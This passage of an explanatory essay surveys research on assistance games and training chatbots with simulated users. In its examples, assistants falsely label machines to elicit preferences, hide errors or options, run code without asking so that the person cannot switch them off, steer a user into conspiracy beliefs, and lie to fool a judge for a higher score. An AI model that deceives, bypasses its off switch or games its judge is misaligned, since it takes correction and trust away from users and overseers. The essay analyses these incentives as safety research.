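Emmons and colleagues test the assistance-game claim in the case most favorable to it, where the assistant fully shares the person's goal and plays optimally. In their version of the game, each player may see only part of the world.

One of their examples supports Laidlaw's claim. An assistant installs software with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person skips it and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals the kind of error that Lang's agent learned to hide.

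Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant shares the person's goal and has no private information, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with what the person sees. Having no private information means that the person can work out everything the assistant sees from their own observations. An action counts as interference if it leaves the person with less information than another available action that has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

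But an assistant that knows something the person doesn't may have to interfere. In another example, the person lists the available versions of a software package and picks one to install. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. If six versions are available and two are compatible, a person choosing blindly from the full list succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, the person always succeeds. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the assistant hides versions.

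Most people would call this a useful filter, and Emmons and colleagues make a similar distinction. Someone who doesn't know the assistant's policy learns less from the short list than from the full one, but someone who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more, because they can also see which versions are compatible. If we judge interference by the whole policy in this way, there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it.

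An assistant may also alter what people see to find out what they want. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers on a cluster, one with an AMD processor (CPU) and the other with an Intel CPU, and has only a slight preference between them. Later, the assistant will have to choose for them between a CPU machine and one with graphics processors (GPUs), and that choice matters much more. If the assistant shows the true specifications now, it learns nothing about whether the person prefers GPUs. If it falsely labels one of the machines as a GPU machine, it can learn this from the person's choice.

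Suppose the reward is 0.1 for the right manufacturer now and 1 for the right type of machine later. With honest labels, the average reward is 0.1 now and 0.5 later, because the assistant has to guess the type. With false labels, it is about 0.05 now, because the person gets their preferred manufacturer only half the time, and 1 later. False labels therefore give a higher total, 1.05 compared with 0.6. The incentive to deceive disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer. It also disappears if the two have agreed on a code in which the choice between AMD and Intel stands for the choice between GPU and CPU, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible that a person would behave this way.

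Human error can give an assistant a reason to withhold information even when the assistant knows nothing the person couldn't learn. In one example, a person must choose between two options for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$, so the odds of picking the better option are $e^d$ to 1, where $d$ is the difference in value the person expects.

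With the summary, the better option is worth 4 on average and the person picks it 98.2% of the time, so the expected payoff is 3.93. With the manual, the person picks the better option 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, so the expected payoff is 3.86. The optimal assistant therefore shows the summary. The gap is small and depends on the Boltzmann assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, but it shows that more information doesn't always help a fallible person.

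Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees one number for every product, while the assistant sees the other number for some of them and can only hide products. In one experiment, with 30,000 simulated games for each setting, the assistant saw its number for two products. When the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the choice itself. As the person chose more carefully, hiding products did more harm, because what only the person knew about those products went unused. An assistant with no private information did worse with every product it hid.

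Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form beliefs that are less certain but right on average. Real users rarely know the policy, though, and the false labels on the cluster work only if the person takes them at face value. That person ends up with a false belief because the assistant was pursuing a goal other than informing them, which fits Lang and colleagues' definition of deception.

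### Acting without asking

An assistant with private information may also have a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the robot off. If the action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the person, acting immediately is worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 0.5, because the person stops the action when it would do harm. A robot that is unsure what the person wants therefore benefits from leaving the off switch alone.

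This argument assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting files, which suits either the old or the new version of the person's operating system. Only the person knows which version they have, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

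| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Person has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Person has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. On version 1.0, approving is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they approve. The average over all four cases is 1.

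The best assistant instead runs the older code directly and asks only about the newer code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. It bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, although both want the same thing. The person on version 2.0 never gets a chance to stop the older code, which fails on that version.

Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three operating systems, if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks, and the pair earns 1 on average. If the person knows the full version number, the best assistant asks about only one of the two kinds of code and runs the other without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. Better communication can also make the assistant ask less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one extra message changes it from always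 asking to almost never asking, although an assistant that can tell the person everything it has seen can always leave the decision to them.

The person earns a higher payoff in these examples, but Garber and colleagues argue that people may still have reason to object, because a payoff function may leave out things they care about, possibly including the ability to stop a machine. They also acknowledge that their games last one round and assume that the person is rational and that asking does not lower the payoff, and that they don't know how often such situations arise in practice.

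*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of separate utility functions instead of relying on the shared payoff. It proves that these functions guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the assistant accepts correction and shutdown, in an adapted version of Garber's game. Under one of its definitions, an off switch works only if an assistant that waits and is then told to stop ends up off.

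### A true reward to train on

The claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive depends on three conditions, the most basic being that the training program has access to the true reward. In the Minecraft game it does, because the program has the plan of the house. For most chatbot requests, nobody can write down the goal in a form that a program can score. Designers would have to estimate the reward from people's judgments or use another model as a judge, as Laidlaw and colleagues propose for language models. If the judge can be fooled, the assistant again has an incentive to hide flaws.

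Modelling the judge's limits helps only partly. Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that correctly accounts for what the person can see. It found the best policy in three of four small simulated cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. In the fourth case, a successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the person's choices can't reveal how much they would mind the difference. Even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the person, several reward functions would fit equally well, and some of them reward hiding errors.

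A true reward also shapes only what the assistant does in training. Many different networks could earn the same score in the training games, and some may do so without keeping track of what the person wants. We therefore can't tell from the incentives alone how a trained network will behave in situations that training didn't cover.

### A correct human model

Emmons and colleagues point out that RLHF can be written as an assistance game in which the person's only move is to choose between two examples of the assistant's work. Seen this way, Lang's agent learns to deceive because its model of the human wrongly assumes that people see everything. A designer who treats the problem as an assistance game could still make the same mistake.

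An error in the human model also affects more than one inference. Lazarski and Fisac note that the assistant's belief update after a move depends on the person's whole policy, because the policy determines how likely that move was under each goal. In Emmons's game with five products, an assistant that wrongly thought the person chose at random would hide four products from someone who could have chosen well. Although the assistant would be trying to help, the person would lose most of their say in the decision.

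The standard training method makes an incentive to deceive more likely, because the simulated person doesn't learn what the assistant is like. Garber and colleagues study a person who ignores what the assistant's choices reveal, and prove that giving this person more information can lower the shared payoff. An assistant trained with such a person could have a reason to keep them less informed. Emmons points out that a person who knows the assistant's policy can't be misled on average, but this gives little protection when the person never uses that knowledge.

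### A goal the assistant cannot change

As the earlier example of a child choosing a career showed, an assistant has a reason to steer what it learns unless the goal is fixed. People's preferences change, and an assistant can influence them. Micah Carroll, who led the Overcooked study, and his co-authors examine the consequences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024).

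In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates conspiracy theories at first, so the first one is worth −100 to him. But it makes him a believer, so each later one is worth +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, two conspiracy theories total 0 and three total 100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will make him a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. It doesn't have to lie about how satisfied he is, because by the end he really is satisfied.

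Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count when a person changes.

| What the assistant maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Reward at each moment, by the preferences the person has then | It pays to create preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Total reward, by the person's final preferences | Earlier objections don't count at all |
| Total reward, by the person's initial preferences | It can lock people into what they once wanted |
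| Reward by the preferences they would have developed without the assistant | It can't help people improve their preferences, and harmful influence can remain |
| Reward at each moment, without changing how preferences develop | It may leave little to do except nothing |
| Immediate reward only | Clickbait still pays, and the assistant can't plan |
| Reward by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
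| Only what every possible version of the person prefers to having no assistant | It may also leave only inaction |

A standard assistance game is closest to the row on initial preferences, because an assistant that assumes a fixed $\theta$ will keep pursuing the goal it inferred at the start. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when he met the system, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he lost interest it would try to revive it. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, and he would lose 10 points per step by his later preferences. Designers could give the assistant a model of how preferences change, but they would then have to pick another row of the table.

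### What defenders can reply

Supporters of assistance games can accept all these examples and still prefer assistance games to RLHF. In Lang's example, hiding errors makes the person worse off, whereas Emmons's assistants hide things only when doing so makes the person better off. An assistant that trains on the true goal gains nothing from looking successful unless looking successful leads to a better result. This claim is narrower than the one in the main text of *AssistanceZero*, though Laidlaw and colleagues write more cautiously in their impact statement that assistance games "could remove" such incentives.

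They could also point out that communication can remedy much of the remaining interference. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person and the assistant can send each other unlimited free messages, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even when the person takes everything at face value and never acts against their immediate interest to send a signal. In practice, reading messages takes time and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant for assistants that can chat. They suggest building assistants that disclose any filtering and let people undo it.

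Defenders can cite a result by Lang and colleagues on human models. If a correct model of the person's beliefs would be enough to identify the true return, then small errors in that model cause only small errors in the estimated return. The result does not cover large errors, such as using a model of five Minecraft players for everybody.

Changing preferences are a problem beyond assistance games too. Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF for chatbots is most like optimising for the person's final preferences, which gives a model an even stronger incentive to influence people. They are cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change even though they have no theory of which preferences should count.

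A similar defense of ignoring the off switch is weaker. An assistant that ignores a mistaken order may be doing what the person would want if they knew more, but the person's ability to stop the assistant matters most when it is wrong about what they want. An assistant with a wrong human model would go ahead just as confidently as one with a correct model.

### What the Minecraft experiments measured

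Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure deception in their Minecraft experiments or report whether the assistant ever misled participants. Their only warning about bad incentives is that an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks might obstruct the builder. The study also had no RLHF assistant to compare with AssistanceZero on honesty.

The game leaves little room for deception, partly because the assistant can't speak. Both players see the same blocks and the person also sees the plan, so the assistant has almost no private information. The theorem of Emmons and colleagues implies that an optimal pair doesn't need interference under those conditions. An assistant that appears honest in Minecraft would therefore be weak evidence that one with private information would behave the same way.

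A better test would need an assistant that knows things the person can't check. For example, in the version of the game where players collect their own materials, the assistant could fetch blocks out of sight and report what it found. Researchers could then compare the number of false reports it makes with the number made by an assistant trained on the same person's approval.

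## Can language models be trained as players in an assistance game?

*AssistanceZero* ends with a sketch of how to train a language model in an assistance game, although a chatbot's replies are harder to score than blocks in a house plan. Laidlaw and colleagues have not built this system, but other groups have built systems with most of the same parts.

### The proposed recipe

Each message is an action, and the conversation so far is the state. The user and the assistant take turns until the user ends the conversation. The hidden goal $\theta$ is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection of tasks people might want done. A language model plays the user with that description in its prompt, and developers can also fine-tune this model on real chats. The assistant sees only the messages. When the conversation ends, another language model judges whether the assistant has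 completed the described task, and its verdict is the reward.

For a programming assistant, the goal can be a set of tests that the finished code should pass. Suppose there are ten tests and the simulated user knows only six. Code that passes those six would satisfy the user, so an assistant trained on the user's approval would get no extra reward for passing the other four. If the reward depends on all ten, the assistant gets more reward by finding bugs that the user would miss.

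### When a question pays

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) uses "football" as an example of ambiguity. GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered.

Suppose someone asks for a football quiz for an office party and is equally likely to mean soccer or American football. The right quiz earns a reward of 1. Having to read and reject the wrong one lowers the reward by 0.3, and having to answer a short question lowers it by 0.1. An assistant that guesses, and tries again if it is wrong, averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, while one that asks first gets 0.9. Asking is better whenever the first guess has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. If an earlier message mentioned a touchdown, the assistant should probably just write the American football quiz.

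A rater who sees only the next message may prefer a guess to a clarifying question, because the question contains no quiz. If raters give a question 0.4, a fitting quiz 1 and the wrong quiz 0, a guess that is right half the time averages 0.5 and scores higher than asking. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this way of collecting ratings is why language models so often answer ambiguous requests without asking.

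### Scoring a reply by what follows

Their remedy is to score a clarifying question by the answer it leads to. They used Google searches that several annotators had answered, and treated each distinct answer as the goal of a separate simulated user. When the assistant asks a question, a model that knows the user's expected answer replies, and then another model answers the original query. The question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. They score direct answers the same way and break ties in their favor, which discourages needless questions. If three in four users mean soccer, a direct answer about soccer scores 0.75, while a question that separates the two meanings can score 1.

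The researchers used these scores to train three small models to prefer the better replies. They measured F1, which falls when the system misses an expected answer or gives a wrong one. Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 when it answered directly, 30.9 when trained to ask questions that an ordinary reward model rated highly, and 36.5 when trained on the outcomes of its questions.

The last method also raised the score from 31.2 to 42.9 on queries with only one right answer, where there should be little to clarify. The simulated user knew the answer. The researchers threw out replies that stated it, but other replies may have contained hints.

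Deciding when to ask was harder. A version based on Llama 2 could choose whether to ask or answer, and it asked about 56% of the time. Its choices matched people's judgments of whether a query was ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, barely better than the 52.1% it would have got by asking equally often at random. The system could ask only one question per conversation.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer tasks. For each possible reply, their program simulates the next few turns with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who has a goal the assistant can't see. It then scores the whole conversation as

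$$S(x, y_\theta) - \min(\lambda n, 1) + E$$

where $S$ measures how well the final result $x$ matches a reference solution $y_\theta$, $n$ is the amount of text, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and $E$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. The reply's reward is the average over the simulated futures.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one that silently converts everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user did not want. Another reply first asks which method to use and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply. Scoring the replies on whether they contained a correct program gave both zero, since the first program was wrong and the second reply had none. Looking two or three turns ahead gave the question a much higher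 reward, because the user's answer led to a correct program.

Training Llama 3.1 8B this way raised the share of coding problems it solved from 9.3% to 13.0%, and of hard mathematics problems from 11.0% to 16.5%. Simply telling the model in its prompt to ask questions gave 11.0% and 12.5%. On a separate test with ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification 53% of the time, up from 16%. It also asked needlessly about 28% of the time, up from 10%.

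Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

These results don't show that uncertainty about the goal taught the model to ask questions. In a pure assistance game, a question is rewarded only if it leads to a better result, whereas this training also rewards engaging conversation. In the writing task, the assistant was supposed to reproduce an article, but the simulated user knew only a summary of it. Even an assistant that learned everything the user knew could not have matched the original text.

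### Training on whole conversations

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) matches the recipe most closely. A language model summarised what real users had wanted in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. A simulated user received one of these summaries, which the assistant never saw, and talked to the assistant for up to five rounds. Two judges who could see the summary gave scores from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward for the whole conversation. The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model.

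The researchers changed only the simulated user between training runs. In the simplest version, a language model followed an instruction to act like a human user. Other versions started from a real user's first message or added a personality trait, such as impatience. The last version was a model fine-tuned to predict what WildChat users wrote next.

They tested three of the assistants on 283 people, who chose writing tasks and compared two assistants' replies side by side for at least five rounds. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 50.6%, no better than chance.

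As in Overcooked, success with the training partner did not carry over to people. The judges scored this assistant 88.5 out of 100 when it worked with the role-player it had trained with, but 72.9 when it worked with the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 82.5 with that user and 88.7 with the role-player, which it had not encountered in training.

On WildBench, which pairs difficult requests from real users with checklists, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user model satisfied 61.5% of the checklist items, up from 51.1% before training. It outperformed the assistant trained with the simplest role-player by the most in creative writing, and the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues think this is because success in mathematics depends mainly on solving the problem. They did not report whether the assistant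 asked more questions.

PPO failed in Minecraft, but a similar method worked here. One likely reason is that these assistants started out as competent chatbots, so most of their replies were already useful.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. Its index, from 0 to 100, combines measures of style, shared information, reactions to errors, task success and ratings. Groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulation scored 76.0.

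Simulated customers gave complete information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the assistant made a mistake. If the user states everything in the first message, the assistant has nothing to ask about, and if the user never objects, it gets no practice with corrections. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap. Combining two simulators with complementary habits was a first step towards closing it.

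A more capable language model does not necessarily make a better simulated user. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model role-playing the user with a larger, more capable one, the assistant trained with it did not improve significantly. A larger fine-tuned user model did help, raising WildBench satisfaction from 61.5% to 64.8%.

Fine-tuning on chat logs may not carry over to other kinds of conversation, though. UserLM-8B, which is also trained on what WildChat users wrote, scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below many models that were simply told to act as customers. People chatting with ChatGPT in 2023 behave differently from customers changing a flight, so developers may need recordings from each setting where they want to use an assistant.

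Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, train the simulated user to rate the assistant as well as talk to it. Before each message, the simulated user writes a private thought, a score from 1 to 5 and a few other notes. It learned to do this from example notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for real conversations. In 909 other conversations, its ratings correlated with those of real users at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models of the same sizes that were only prompted.

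Training with these ratings as the reward raised the share of WildBench checklist items that a small assistant satisfied from 28.8% to 41.4%. Rewards from a separate judge gave 41.1% and took more than twice as much computation. Ratings from an ordinary prompted user gave 40.5%, so in this test the more realistic user added about one percentage point.

### Tracking goals without training

An assistant can also use the framework while it talks to someone, with no extra training. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), including Hadfield-Menell, who introduced CIRL, wrote that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. They argue that standard assistance games don't fit conversation because these games assume a fixed goal from a known set. Someone planning a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients",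 then settle on a vanilla cake for twelve, and mention only later that it can't contain dairy.

The system keeps a list of possible goals in plain English. After each exchange, a language model adds new candidates, removes unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs. The system records the wins $\alpha$ and losses $\beta$ of each set of goals, and acts on those whose average, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is high enough and whose uncertainty is low enough. It can discuss the others further.

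On 30 multiple-choice questions, this method always ranked the right option first when the list contained it, while a model asked to pick the most likely option was right about 60% of the time. When the method had to come up with the candidates itself, it was right 33% of the time, no better than a model that answered directly. Like the planners that needed a list of gems or table settings, it can't infer a goal that isn't on its list.

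Across shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the system matched or beat assistants that used only the conversation, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models played the users and did most of the judging. The proposed reward is the number of the user's current goals that the assistant has satisfied. An assistant trained on it could earn more reward by encouraging people to adopt easy goals, much as Carroll's recommender did by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

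### Is the goal really hidden?

The table compares the projects with the recipe.

| Project | Goal | Simulated user | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One user's expected answer | Model trained to reply as that user | Match with the expected answer |
| Wu and colleagues | A document, program or solution | Role-playing model | Match with the reference, brevity and engagement |
| Suh and colleagues | Summary of a real user's intent | Role-playing or fine-tuned model | Two judges who see the intent |
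| Naous and colleagues | Summary of a real user's intent | Fine-tuned model that rates replies | The simulated user's own rating |
| Ma and colleagues | A list that changes during the conversation | Role-playing model | None, because there is no training |

The first three projects all train an assistant on a goal that it can't see in its input. But keeping the goal out of the input may not be enough to hide it, because a language model can remember public test material from earlier training. Zhang and colleagues avoided chat-tuned versions of their models because developers had already trained those versions on one of the question collections.

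The goals are also much simpler than a house plan. A goal such as "rewrite this text concisely" may fit in the user's first message, leaving the assistant little to infer. Laidlaw and colleagues expected questions from the assistant to become worthwhile mainly when a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages.

None of the trained systems uses AssistanceZero's goal prediction and search. CollabLLM simulates future conversation turns only during training, with a simulated user who already knows the goal. The assistant's ordinary replies then have to reflect what it learned from those simulations. Ellis and colleagues' programming assistant learns to preserve the user's influence instead of inferring the user's goal.

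### Fooling the judge

Laidlaw and colleagues say that an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from an equally capable judge who knew the task. But if the assistant can fool the judge too, training no longer rewards the true goal.

Suppose an assistant has failed at part of a task. An honest report scores 4 points out of 10. A false claim of success scores 9 if the judge believes it and 0 if not, so lying has the higher expected score when the chance of being believed is above 4/9. A capable judge may still miss the lie if it reads only the conversation and cannot check whether the booking went through or the program ran. The judge is then like the person in Lang's example who reads a log with the errors removed.

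Suh and colleagues expected some overfitting to their judges, so they used three other language models to score WildBench. Their results also show that judges' scores can be a poor guide to which assistant people prefer. Training with the simplest role-player raised the assistant's score with that partner by 20 points out of 100 but did not make people prefer it. Training with the fine-tuned user raised the score by about 22 points, and people preferred that assistant 58% of the time. The difference is partly due to the simulated users, but going by the judges' scores alone, the two assistants improved about equally.

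When Zhou and colleagues asked language models to rate conversations that people had also rated, the models' ratings were too high. GPT-5.1 overestimated overall quality by 18% of the scale. A reward computed by a program is harder to game, but it may leave out things people care about. The customer-service benchmark in the same study checks whether the final database is correct, and its results were only weakly related to how good people thought the service was. Hidden tests for code also don't check whether the program is readable or whether the user wanted it at all.

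Naous and colleagues save computation by removing the separate judge, but this moves the method back towards training on approval. They make the simulated user more realistic by having it rate only what a real user could notice, so an assistant trained on these ratings gains nothing by fixing a flaw the user can't see. In a programming task, it would again be rewarded only for passing the six tests the user knows about.

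### Does the framework matter to modern AI?

Chan thought his bandit paper had little influence because assistance games were difficult to apply to large models. He also thought the formalism had not produced many useful ideas. He wrote that by 2022 the field had settled on RLHF, a much cruder method than CIRL.

Nora Belrose wrote in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that researchers widely regarded the assistance-game agenda as "mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", citing the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Alex Turner. A commenter objected that the links she gave did not support this. Another version of the essay says only that such agendas have not been significantly integrated into modern systems.

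Shah replied that Belrose had misdescribed his view. He separates what an AI system should do from how to make it do that. Assistance games address the first question and deep learning the second, so a developer can use deep learning to solve an assistance game. He also said that chatbots such as ChatGPT had turned out much like the assistants the theory describes, although he doubted that the research had done much to cause this. He was mildly against further work on assistance games because he considers it more urgent to work out how to make AI systems do what they should.

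When asked, Turner said he was moderately confident that the framework was mostly irrelevant. The commenter who had raised the objection gave the clearest defence, and thought researchers could do this kind of work with modern deep learning.

Elsewhere, Shah has called assistance games a good way to think about how a large model should behave once people are using it. He was less sure how they apply to training, when there is usually no person in the loop. Simulated users partly address this by standing in for the person during training. Suh's results suggest that this can help, but only if the simulated users behave enough like real people.

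How widely the idea has been taken up depends on what counts as an assistance game. The entry *Assistance games, assistive agents* in an online review of AI safety research lists five works, including AssistanceZero and Ellis's programming assistant, but none of the projects that train chatbots with simulated users. Yet Suh's project has a goal hidden from the assistant, a partner who knows the goal and a reward that depends on it. Suh and colleagues cite AssistanceZero when they explain why their assistant can't see the user's intent. They also used computers from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre whose funding also supported AssistanceZero.

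Researchers at Microsoft and Google worked on two of the other projects, so companies have some interest in the approach. But the trained assistants had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest chatbots, and the published work does not show whether any company trains its main models this way. Chan's point about difficulty still applies to the full method, which uses explicit predictions and planning. A simpler version without them already works on small language models.
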